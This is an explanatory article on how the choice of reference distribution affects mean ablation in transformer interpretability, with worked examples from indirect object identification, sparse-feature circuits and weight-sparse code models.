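# Choosing the reference distribution for mean ablation in interpretability research

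## What is mean ablation, and where does the reference distribution come in?

Mean ablation is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal parts of trained neural networks to try to work out what they compute. A researcher picks a part of the network, replaces its output with its average output over a collection of texts, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If the network's predictions get worse, they probably depended on information in the original output that the average lacks. The collection of texts used to compute the average is called the reference distribution. Researchers have used collections as different as a hundred addition problems and a model's pretraining data.

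### The running sum inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then go through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. An MLP block is a small network that processes each token's vector separately.

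Heads and MLP blocks do not overwrite the vector. They add to it, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, show in two equations:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_j(x_i), \qquad x_{i+2} = x_{i+1} + m(x_{i+1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the running sum, or residual stream, as it enters a layer, $h_j$ is the output of the layer's $j$-th head, and $m$ is the output of its MLP block. The equations leave out a rescaling step that GPT-2 applies before each block. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get a higher probability of being the next token.

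A component is any part of a model that a researcher can ablate: a head, an MLP block, a single neuron inside that block, a channel of a vector, or a feature extracted by another method. An activation is the value a component takes on a particular input, written $a(x)$ for component $a$ and input $x$. It is a vector for a head and a single number for a neuron. Heads and MLP blocks contribute by addition, so a researcher can replace one term of the sum without altering the rest of the model. Every later layer then computes from the changed sum.

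### The running example: indirect object identification

The best-known testing ground for ablation is a small language task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied in GPT-2 small. They named it indirect object identification, or IOI. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give this example of a prompt:

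> When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for

The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences by filling 15 templates with names from a list of 100 English first names and with common places and objects.

They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here the repeated name. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

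The same study introduced a second kind of sentence, the ABC prompt. It comes from the same templates but contains three unrelated names, so that no name is the right answer. The example in Miller and colleagues is:

> When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for

An ABC prompt keeps the grammar of the task but removes the repetition that makes the task solvable. Wang and colleagues used these prompts only to compute average activations in GPT-2 small.

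They wanted to find a circuit, which is a subset of components, or of the connections between them, that carries out a task. Their circuit has 26 attention heads. In outline, some heads detect that a name has occurred before, others carry that signal to the end of the sentence, and a group the paper calls name movers copies the remaining name into the output.

### Replacing an activation

Observation alone cannot establish that a model's answer depends on a particular attention head. The head may attend to the right name on every prompt and still make no difference to the answer, because later layers don't use its output or because other heads supply the same information. To learn whether the answer depends on the head, a researcher has to intervene on it. Ablation does this by replacing a component's activation during a run of the model to remove the information it carries. The kinds of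 ablation differ in what they replace the activation with.

In mean ablation the replacement is the component's average activation over texts $d$ drawn from a reference distribution $D$:

$$\mu_D = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim D}\,[a(d)]$$

The model then runs on $x$ with $a(x)$ set to $\mu_D$. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) writes this as $M(x;\, \mathrm{do}(a = \mu_D))$, where $M$ is the model and "do" is causal inference notation for setting a value by hand.

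To mean-ablate a name mover in the IOI task, a researcher runs GPT-2 small on a batch of ABC prompts and averages the head's outputs at the last token. The researcher then runs the model on an ordinary IOI prompt, adding this average to the residual stream in place of the head's output. The later layers run normally, and the change in logit difference shows how much worse the model does at the task. Wang and colleagues computed a separate average for each template because the same token position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another. They averaged over ABC prompts because an average over IOI sentences would still contain the information that a name occurs twice.

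However the average is computed, the component no longer responds to the particular names in the prompt. It adds a fixed vector to the running sum, as a constant bias term would. García-Carrasco and colleagues used this to shrink a model. They replaced the heads and MLP blocks that a task did not need with constants, or removed them entirely, which cut the parameter count by up to 82.77%.

Three other replacements appear throughout the literature:

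- Zero ablation inserts a vector of zeros, which is the same as deleting the component's term from the sum. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a kind of built-in offset.
- Resample ablation inserts the component's activation on another single input. Researchers usually repeat it with many inputs, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out the difference from mean ablation: resampling averages the effects of many replacements, while mean ablation averages the activations first and measures one effect.
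- Optimal ablation inserts the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected loss, loss being a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, who proposed it, start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

### Importance and faithfulness

Researchers use ablation in two ways. They may remove one component and measure how much the model's behavior degrades, or remove everything except a proposed circuit and measure how much of the behavior remains. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a practical guide, associates single replacements with exploration, when a researcher is searching a model for relevant components, and mass replacements with confirmation, when there is already a circuit to check.

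A component's importance for a task is the gap in performance between the intact model and the model with that component ablated. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies language models that learn "off-by-one" addition from examples such as 1+1=3. Ablating a handful of attention heads made the models return to ordinary addition, with accuracy falling to 0% on the off-by-one task and rising to 100% on the ordinary one. For mean ablation, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with their average over 100 standard addition problems. Zero ablation and a replacement specific to each prompt gave the same result, so in this case the conclusion does not depend on the replacement value.

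Most gaps are smaller and harder to interpret. A drop in performance shows that the network was sensitive to a disturbance at that point, but not necessarily that it needed what the component computed. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separated the two in image classifiers. They replaced each block's output with its mean over 256 images, then applied a disturbance of exactly the same size with its channels shuffled, which destroys any relation to what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the block whose mean ablation did the most harm would usually be considered the most important. Ablating it lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, but the shuffled disturbance lowered it by 1.29. Results differed in other networks. In one layer of DeiT-Small, an attention-only classifier, mean ablation lowered accuracy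 by 9.7 points and the shuffled version by 5.4, so the lost content did matter there. The size of the disturbance is the distance between $a(x)$ and $\mu_D$, so it changes with the reference distribution.

Faithfulness is how closely the model reproduces its full behaviour when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. For IOI the usual measure is the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers. Write $\Delta_M(x)$ for the logit difference of the full model on prompt $x$, and $\Delta_C(x)$ for the logit difference once everything outside the circuit is ablated. The share, as Miller and colleagues define it, is the second as a percentage of the first:

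$$100 \cdot \frac{\Delta_C(x)}{\Delta_M(x)}$$

At 100% the circuit matches the full model. Above 100% it gives the right name a larger logit advantage than the full model does, and below zero it gives the wrong name the higher logit. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing. Their circuit's average was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which is about 3.10, or 87%. They ablated only the attention heads outside the circuit and left the MLP blocks running.

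Some later studies subtract a baseline. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, define faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the average score on the task, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\emptyset$ the empty circuit, that is, the model with every eligible component ablated. The score is 0 for a circuit that does no better than the empty one and 1 for a circuit that matches the full model. Under mean ablation the reference distribution enters this formula twice. It sets the constants that surround the circuit, and it also sets the baseline, because the empty circuit consists of nothing but those constants. Two teams that average over different texts are therefore measuring against different zero points as well as testing the circuit in different surroundings.

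A thorough study ablates everything outside the circuit and, in a separate test, ablates the circuit itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero, which makes circuits easier to isolate. One task is to choose between a single and a double quotation mark at the end of a string. A circuit of 12 tiny components and 9 connections does this almost perfectly when everything else is fixed at its mean. Across their tasks, ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance. Together, the two results make a stronger case than either alone, because the first shows that the circuit is sufficient when the rest of the network is held at its mean, and the second shows that the rest of the network needs the circuit.

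### The missing argument

Mean ablation requires a choice of $D$, but its definition does not specify one. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the method as overwriting activations with their "dataset mean", without naming a dataset. García-Carrasco and colleagues refer to an average over "some reference distribution". Kousar and Zia include the reference distribution among the choices that ablation studies often leave implicit.

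Papers that do specify the reference distribution choose very different ones. Li and Janson average over prompts from the task under study. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) similarly computes the average and the loss on the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues (2026) still average, template by template, over ABC prompts, which are task prompts altered to remove the answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise averages over corrupted versions of the target task's inputs. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* averages over addition problems, which belong to a neighbouring task. Gao and colleagues go furthest from the task and freeze each component at its mean over the pretraining distribution, which in their case is Python code. For GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web text, the equivalent would be an average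 over web pages.

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 4.0 over IOI sentences and 0.5 over web pages, and is 4.2 on one particular IOI prompt. Replacing that activation with the IOI average changes it by 0.2, which will hardly affect the model's output, while replacing it with the web-page average changes it by 3.7, which may make the model answer incorrectly. Two researchers could both correctly report using mean ablation, yet one would conclude that the neuron is irrelevant to the task and the other that the task depends on it.

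## What does an average erase, and what does it leave in place?

Mean ablation removes the information that varies across the reference distribution and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues explained this rule with the example of a head that outputs a name. The name changes from prompt to prompt, so an average over many prompts favours no particular name. But the head always outputs some name, so the average still makes names in general more likely. Miller and colleagues point out that resample ablation follows the same rule. They consider this an advantage of both methods, because a researcher can study one narrow task while the model continues to handle ordinary grammar.

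The choice of reference distribution therefore determines which information is removed. For a head's output on an IOI sentence, averaging over other IOI sentences erases little besides the identity and order of the names. Averaging over ABC prompts also erases the fact that one name is repeated. Averaging over web pages erases nearly everything, because in most web text the next token is not expected to be a name.

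Sometimes the constant content is what a researcher wants to remove. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, tried to stop GPT-2 from producing toxic text by cutting connections between components. In one version, they replaced activations with averages over the training set. Averages over toxic comments instead would have kept whatever those comments have in common.

The mix of classes in the reference set also matters. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers paired every true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact, then placed each possible replacement value on a scale where +1 is the neuron's own activation on the prompt, −1 is its activation on the paired statement and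 0 is the midpoint. If a fraction $q$ of the reference set belongs to the same class as the prompt, the mean lands on average at $2q-1$. A balanced set gives 0, which erases the verdict. If 90% of the set is true, the mean lands at +0.8 for a true prompt and −0.8 for a false one, so the ablated neuron still signals "true" whatever the statement.

### Variance plus shift

A short derivation makes the rule exact for one simple measure of disturbance, the squared change in the component's activation. Let $T$ be the distribution of task prompts, $\mu_T$ the component's task mean and $c$ any constant that replaces the activation. Write the change as two steps, from the activation to the task mean and from the task mean to the constant:

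$$a(x) - c = (a(x) - \mu_T) + (\mu_T - c)$$

Squaring this and averaging over the task produces a cross term, $2(\mu_T - c)\cdot\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}[a(x)-\mu_T]$. It equals zero, because deviations from a mean average out to zero. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\,\|a(x)-c\|^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\,\|a(x)-\mu_T\|^2}_{\text{variance on the task}} \;+\; \underbrace{\|\mu_T-c\|^2}_{\text{squared shift}}$$

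The variance does not depend on $c$. Any constant removes all of the component's variation across the task, because a constant does not change with the prompt. (Wang and colleagues' averages do change slightly, since they differ by template.) The reference distribution affects only the squared shift. With the task mean, the shift is zero and only the variance is left. A general-text mean $\mu_G$ adds $\|\mu_T-\mu_G\|^2$ to the disturbance, which is 3.5 squared, or 12.25, for the earlier neuron with averages of 4.0 and 0.5. Zero ablation fits the same formula with $c=0$, so its squared shift is $\|\mu_T\|^2$.

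The mean shift consists of whatever is constant across the task but different in the reference texts. If the task uses IOI sentences and the reference texts are ABC prompts, the shift is mostly the repeated name. If the reference texts are web pages, it also includes the names, sentence structure, text length and anything else that distinguishes a short template from an ordinary page.

Researchers disagree about whether this difference belongs in a measure of importance. Li and Janson divide the damage from ablation into deletion, the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, the insertion of false or inconsistent information. In their example, a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information is missing, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier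 puts all its probability on the wrong label. Every constant deletes the same amount of information, so on this view any extra damage from a badly chosen constant is spoofing, and a good measure should exclude it.

Wang and colleagues wanted to include some of that damage. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so the repetition does not help the model tell one IOI sentence from another, but a model that did not detect it could not do the task. The algebra cannot settle the disagreement, because the two papers address different questions. A task mean is suited to studying how a model distinguishes between prompts of the same kind, but studying how it does the task at all requires a reference distribution that lacks some of what those prompts share.

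### How large the constant part can be

A large constant part can make an uninformative component look important. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a direction in activation space that always has a large value and barely varies. If later layers use it as an offset, setting it to zero does a lot of damage, even though the direction carries no useful information about the input. The paper therefore replaces directions with their dataset means. By the equation above, any constant far from the task mean produces a large shift, so a general-text mean can cause the same problem.

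*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) measured how much of a block's mean squared output in a trained model comes from its mean. The same share of the squared change under zero ablation comes from removing that mean. In one attention block, the share was 45.2% along the residual stream's average direction and 1.4% across all other directions. In the MLP block, it was 0.3% for both. Zeros and dataset means would therefore be almost interchangeable for these blocks, except for the attention block's output along the average direction. Narrower texts vary less, so the shares would probably be higher on IOI sentences.

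*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the most extreme cases, called massive activations, which are a handful of values thousands of times larger than the typical one. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged 2,556.8 over 100 sequences with a standard deviation of 141.0, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. Under zero ablation, the shift in its mean would account for 99.7% of the expected squared change in that activation.

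When Sun and colleagues set these activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 5.47 to infinity. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set the activations to their means over 100 sequences of general text, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%, so the model's performance evidently depended on the activations' constant value and not on their variation.

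In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models and found that the harm from zeros varied greatly. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B and from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Using means instead of zeros left perplexity unchanged in all three models. The researchers found no clear indicator of which models zeros would harm. Both studies compared means with zeros, and both used general text to compute the means and run the language tests. They show that a large shift can be ruinous or nearly harmless, but they do not measure the shift between a task mean and a general-text mean.

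Part of the explanation must lie in how later layers use the activation. If the output depends on it linearly, through a fixed matrix $W$, then the expected squared change in the output splits in the same way:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\,\|W(a(x)-\mu_T)\|^2 + \|W(\mu_T-c)\|^2$$

A large shift does no harm if $W$ maps it to zero. Li and Janson note that the task mean is the best constant by this measure too, even if $W$ changes from prompt to prompt, as long as $W$ is independent of the activation.

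### Two heads and two metrics

Researchers rarely report squared changes. They report the effect on a score, and some shifts leave some scores unchanged. For example, a hypothetical model might have two heads that write directly to the logits of an IOI prompt.

Head N outputs 4 on every task prompt and averages 0.5 on web text. It adds its output to the logit of every name. Head S outputs +3 when the first name in the sentence is the right answer and −3 when the second is. It adds its output to the first name's logit and subtracts it from the second's, so it always raises the right name's logit by 3 and lowers the wrong name's by 3. The two signs are equally common in the task, so S averages 0 there, as it does on web text.

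With the task mean, N keeps its output of 4 and nothing changes. With the web mean its output falls to 0.5, and every name loses 3.5. S drops to 0 under either average, which lowers the right name by 3 and raises the wrong one by 3. The drop in score after each ablation is therefore:

| Score | Reference distribution | Drop from ablating N | Drop from ablating S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right name | Task prompts | 0 | 3 |
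| Logit of the right name | Web text | 3.5 | 3 |
| Logit difference | Task prompts | 0 | 6 |
| Logit difference | Web text | 0 | 6 |

Head S matters more than head N under the task mean when measured by the correct name's logit, but N matters more under the web mean. The logit difference ranks the heads the same way under both means, because N raises both names' logits equally and its contribution cancels. Ranking the heads by squared change in activation gives the same reversal as the correct name's logit. The squared change is 0 for N and 9 for S under the task mean, and 12.25 for N and 9 for S under the web mean.

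An ablation can leave the logit difference unchanged and still make the model much less likely to complete the sentence correctly. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%. Suppose it gives that probability on a prompt where the logit difference is 3.56. The wrong name then has a probability of about 1.4%, and other tokens share the rest. If an ablation lowers every name's logit by 3.5 and changes nothing else, the logit difference is still 3.56, but the right name's probability falls to about 3% because nearly all the probability is now on tokens that aren't names.

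A result from mean ablation therefore depends on the combination of corpus and metric. Under the web mean, "Head N does not matter" is true if the metric is the logit difference, but false if it is the correct name's logit or probability. Readers need to know both choices to tell what the ablation tested.

The cancellation also depends on the task. The names vary between IOI prompts, so a constant output is unlikely to favour the right one systematically. In a true/false task, the answers are always the same two words, and a component can add a constant preference for "true". If a general-text mean removes that preference, the logit difference falls on true statements and rises on false ones. These changes cancel only in an average over a balanced set. Ahmad and colleagues generalise this result to linear models with any number of answers. A constant replacement removes the part of the signal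 that distinguishes the answers and shifts the part they have in common, but it cannot reverse the signal.

The example also assumes that no other component responds to N or S. In the four models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 of 81 later units responded in proportion to the change in the verdict neurons, and 52 of those 68 counteracted those neurons. If a later component in the invented model cancelled a third of whatever S wrote, ablating S would also end the cancellation, and the logit difference would fall by 4 instead of 6. The model would still be linear, but the measured drop would no longer equal the head's own contribution.

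### Where the linear account fails

Transformers are not linear. Suppose a neuron in a later layer reads the output of S through a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. On real prompts the neuron outputs 3 half of the time and 0 the other half, so it averages 1.5. When a researcher replaces S with its mean of 0, the neuron outputs 0 on every prompt. The ablation leaves the average of S unchanged but lowers the neuron's average output by 1.5.

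Let $y$ be a component's output and $f$ be what the rest of the network does with it. $f(\mathbb{E}[y])$ and $\mathbb{E}[f(y)]$ are always equal if $f$ is linear, but they generally differ otherwise. If $f$ is convex, as ReLU is, then $f(\mathbb{E}[y]) \le \mathbb{E}[f(y)]$ by Jensen's inequality. So at the point of ablation, replacing $y$ with its task mean removes only variation, but further downstream it can also change things that were constant across the task.

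Head S also never outputs 0 on a task prompt. Its mean of 0 lies between two values that the later layers can use, but those layers may have had no training on anything in between. They may treat 0 as an absence of information, as the researcher intends, or respond in a way they never would to a real prompt. The developers of causal scrubbing, a method that tests explanations by resampling activations, object to means partly for this reason. Another problem is that an average over only a few prompts retains some of their individual content.

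Ahmad and colleagues found that a mean can be neutral on average without being neutral for individual prompts. On their scale, the mean of a balanced set averages 0, but for some pairs of statements it lay as far as 5.1 from the midpoint. In these pairs, the neuron's activations for "true" and "false" are so close together that even a modest distance from the overall mean is several times the difference between them.

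Mean ablation can also change signals that other heads wrote, because the model normalises the residual stream before each block and before the final logits. In the simplified form that Li and Janson use, normalisation divides each vector by its length. Suppose S writes 3 or −3 to one coordinate of the residual stream and other heads have written 4 to another. The length is 5 in both cases, so the 4 becomes 0.8. Replacing S's output with its mean of 0 reduces the length to 4, so the 4 becomes 1, which makes an unrelated signal 25% stronger. The constant output of head N can affect the logit difference after all, because it changes the length that the model divides by.

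Attention is also nonlinear. A head scores the available tokens and turns the scores into weights with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose nine of ten tokens have a score of 0 and the last has a score of +3 or −3, depending on S. The last token receives 69% of the attention when its score is +3 and 0.6% when it is −3, which averages to 35%. With S at its mean, the score is 0 and the token receives 10%. Large constants can also affect attention. Sun and colleagues found that once massive activations appear, later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens that carry them.

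How much these effects distort a real measurement depends on the component. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of accounting for the final normalisation step when they related the name movers' outputs to the logits, and the results hardly changed. Ahmad and colleagues checked whether rescaling could explain how later units reacted to their interventions, and it accounted for at most 4.5% of the effect they audited. The distortion is probably larger for massive activations, because they make up most of the length of the vectors they belong to.

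There is stronger evidence that the mean is often a poor constant. Li and Janson compared the task mean with optimal ablation for each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, replacing its output with the optimal constant caused 33.0% as much loss as replacing it with the mean. Both constants carry equally little information about the prompt, so by their reasoning about two thirds of this component's apparent importance came from the choice of constant. Some of the gap may reflect their measure of loss, which compares probability distributions instead of squared errors, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with a roughly linear network.

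An older paper, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), supports the same conclusion. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, it found that replacing a unit's activation with zero did significantly less damage than replacing it with the unit's mean over the training set, even though the mean is closer to the actual activations on average, at least on the training images. A plausible reason is that units in such networks are often exactly zero on real images, so later layers often receive zero as input but may rarely receive the mean.

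The linear account can still be a fair approximation for small disturbances. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the responses of later units at three replacement values between −1 and +1 on their scale, then tested the lines at two values in between. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Below −1, the responses levelled off. They tested only one task and read the verdict at a single token.

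General-text means are more likely than task means to fall outside that range. Ahmad and colleagues place a replacement value $v$ at $2(m-v)/\Delta$ on their scale, where $m$ is the midpoint between the activations on the two paired prompts and $\Delta$ is the activation on the paired prompt minus the activation on the prompt itself. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.5 on one kind of task prompt and 4.5 on the other, and averages 0.5 on web text. The balanced task mean of 4 would be at 0 on the scale. For the prompts with an activation of 4.5, the web mean would be at −7, well past the point where the measured responses stopped following a straight line.

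## Why do some researchers average over task prompts and others over general text?

Researchers who average over task prompts usually want to know how a model chooses between possible answers, and they assume it has already recognised the task. Those who average over general text either want to explain that recognition too, or want to edit a model that must keep working on ordinary text. A component that only signals the type of input text therefore counts as part of the mechanism only when researchers average over general text.

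### The case for task prompts

Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts so that an ablation would remove the signal that a name is repeated but keep what these prompts share with IOI sentences, such as the grammar and the expectation that a name comes next. An average over IOI sentences can preserve that signal, which comes from duplicate token heads. These heads act at the second occurrence of a name and write the position of the first. If every sentence in a template repeats the first name, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", a duplicate token head writes nearly the same thing on every prompt, so its average over IOI sentences contains nearly the whole signal. Replacing the head's output with that average would change almost nothing, and a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use the head.

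Wang and colleagues made the same distinction between task and background when they searched for the circuit. They used a method they call path patching, which runs the model on an IOI sentence but gives chosen later components a head's output from the matching ABC sentence. They started with the heads that directly affected the logits and worked backwards to the heads that influence those. The search could not find a head that behaves the same way on both kinds of sentence, and such a head would have seemed unimportant in the later tests too.

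*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* applies similar reasoning to learned features. These come from sparse autoencoders, networks that express a model's activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The researchers placed four autoencoders about ten layers apart on the residual stream of Gemma 9B, a Google language model. They searched for the smallest set of features that would preserve the logit difference when they set every other feature to its mean for that token position.

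One of their tasks shows the model a Python dictionary of names and ages and then looks up a name. If the name is in the dictionary, the model should predict the first digit of the age. Otherwise it should predict "Traceback", the word that opens a Python error message. Every prompt is Python code, so a feature that signals Python has much the same value throughout, and replacing it with its mean roughly preserves that value. The researchers gave this reason for using means when a reader asked how zeros or a single global mean would perform, but their reply contained no measurements. They argued that with zeros, the circuit would need every feature that any part of the task relies on, including features common to all their tasks, many of which they didn't care about. With means, one of their circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features.

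That figure depends heavily on the constants. Later layers read from the residual stream, which in this circuit contained fewer than 20 features that responded to the prompt, plus the averages of all the others. Those averages describe a typical task prompt, token by token, so the few responsive features are enough to determine the right answer. They probably wouldn't be enough with averages from web pages, which would contain little sign of Python or of a dictionary lookup.

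A small circuit found with task means can still be very useful, for example in predicting the full model's mistakes. In the dictionary task, the circuit relied on features that detect any repeated token, even when the repeated name is not one of the dictionary's keys. The researchers therefore expected the model to fail if the name appeared elsewhere in the dictionary. To test this on the full model, with nothing ablated, they swapped the keys and values, so that ages pointed to names, and looked up "Ethan". The right answer was an error message, but Gemma 9B gave the digit 1 a probability of 66% and "Traceback" only 8%.

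### What a task mean hides

Averaging over task prompts gives a smaller circuit, but it hides any machinery that works the same way on every prompt, because the ablation leaves that machinery on. For example, some prompts in the dictionary task contain the looked-up name twice and others don't, so the features that detect repeated tokens vary and the circuit has to include them. In the IOI task, every prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve these features and the circuit could leave them out. The model might use identical features in both tasks, but the researcher would find them only in the dictionary task. The Gemma researchers, like Wang and colleagues, paired their IOI prompts with sentences about three different people.

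The same thing would happen in a study of how a model refuses harmful requests if every prompt were harmful. The average would retain the signal that a request is harmful, so ablating the components that detect harm would appear to change nothing. The task mean hid the effect of ablating head N in the earlier two-head example in the same way.

Leaving task recognition out of a circuit matters for some claims and not others. The circuit can still support a claim about how the model picks Mary over John. It can't support a claim to have found everything the model needs for the task, or a prediction about when the model will start treating a text as an instance of the task. It also doesn't explain what the model does with a text it fails to recognise.

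Averaging over a wider range of tasks can reveal some of the components that a single-task average hides. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studies function-vector heads. When a prompt gives a few worked examples and the model has to apply the same rule to a new case, these heads carry a summary of the rule. To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average at the last token over 29 tasks. If they had averaged over a single task, such as giving the opposite of a word, the average would have still contained the rule, and the head would have looked unnecessary. An average over 29 tasks blends many rules together but preserves what all such prompts have in common, such as the fact that an answer comes next.

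The most precise task means can only be computed from prompts that line up token by token. When a task has no template, researchers can still pool all positions into a single average, so *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* overstates the problem when it claims that they must use zeros. But a pooled average no longer describes a typical prompt in the way that made the small circuit possible.

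*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) examines whether the performance of models trained to reason at length depends on certain attention heads across a whole benchmark. It describes mean ablation as better suited to rebuilding a minimal circuit on tightly controlled prompts. In preliminary experiments, the feasible kinds of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. One pilot compared sets of five heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition mathematics, using averages that depended on token position. The hundredth token of one solution has little in common with the hundredth token of another, so these averages may not represent anything the model ever computes. But the groups of heads may also have differed less than the researchers expected, and the weak separation alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

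### The case for pretraining data

Gao and colleagues wanted to understand a behaviour all the way from the input tokens to the answer. They trained sparse transformers on Python code generated by GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. In the sparsest, about 999 in 1,000 weights are zero. They wrote 20 simple tasks for these models, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For example, a model might have to choose between closing one bracket or two, or between "in" and a colon in a line that begins a loop.

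For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it. A node is a single neuron or channel, which is much smaller than an attention head. They trained an on-off switch for every node, minimising both the task loss and the number of nodes kept. Each switch had the same setting for all prompts and token positions. When a node was off, they replaced its activation with its mean over the pretraining data. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

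At any given loss, the circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code about equally well. This supports the claim that sparse training makes circuits smaller, but it is not evidence for using the pretraining mean, because the comparison varied the model and not the ablation constant. Checking that ablating a circuit ruins the task is a more direct test of whether the circuit is real. The larger circuits achieved lower loss, and removing them harmed the model slightly more.

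Pruned models were often badly calibrated, so Gao and colleagues fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits before measuring the loss. This makes the target loss easier to reach, and they write that it is unclear whether the step is justified in general. Suppose a circuit gives the right token a logit only 0.5 higher than the wrong one. Counting just these two tokens, the right one gets a probability of 62% and the loss is 0.47, which misses the target. If the fitted scale multiplies the logits by four, the margin becomes 2, the probability 88% and the loss 0.13. The circuit now meets the target, although it contains no more information than before. A general-text mean can shift activations a long way from their usual values on a task, and recalibration may hide part of the resulting damage.

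Gao and colleagues argue for mean ablation because patching, which replaces an activation on one prompt with the corresponding activation on a paired prompt, can miss information that the two prompts share. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable was created as a set (`current = set()`) or a string (`current = ""`), so that it can later follow the variable's name with `.add` or `+=`. The paired prompts differ only in how the code creates the variable. Because both use the same variable name, the replacement activation still carries that name, and patching ignores the part of the circuit that copies it. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that patching made good scores much easier to achieve but led to unsatisfying circuits.

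This argument counts against patching within pairs more than against task means, because the variable's name changes from pair to pair and an average over the whole task would erase it too. In another version of the task, the name is always `current`. Using the pretraining mean, Gao and colleagues found a circuit for this version in which one attention head appears to copy the name onto the token that shows the variable's type. A later head uses the name to find that token and brings the type to the end of the prompt. A task mean at each token position would retain the name, so pruning could remove the copying step from the circuit. This is probably the best example of what a general-text mean can add, although they didn't prune the same model with a task mean to confirm the difference.

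The pretraining mean also gives each node the same ablated value in every task. With task means, an ablated node could have 20 different values in 20 circuits, so comparing the circuits would partly mean comparing those values. Gao and colleagues hope eventually to read circuits from their connections without data from any particular task, and a single value suits that goal. They are still some way from it. The main parts of their circuit for closing strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses 9, and only some of the nodes they examined had a single meaning across the pretraining data.

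"General text" also means something different for each model. Gao and colleagues' models were trained only on Python, so the fact that a text is Python is constant across the reference distribution and is preserved in the average. The Gemma researchers used task means to keep that same fact out of their circuits. For a model trained on the whole web, averaging over pretraining data would remove it, and a circuit for the same coding task would have to include whatever recognises Python. Gao and colleagues' reference distribution is broad for their models but much narrower than web text, so their results do not show how large a circuit would become in an ordinary language model if activations were averaged over web text.

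### Zeros in place of the pretraining mean

A replication in February 2026 tested some of these results on English, using weight-sparse models trained on short, simple stories. The models were pruned on three tasks: matching "he" or "she" to a name, completing a simplified form of IOI, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, as Gao and colleagues had found, though the evidence was weaker on the punctuation task.

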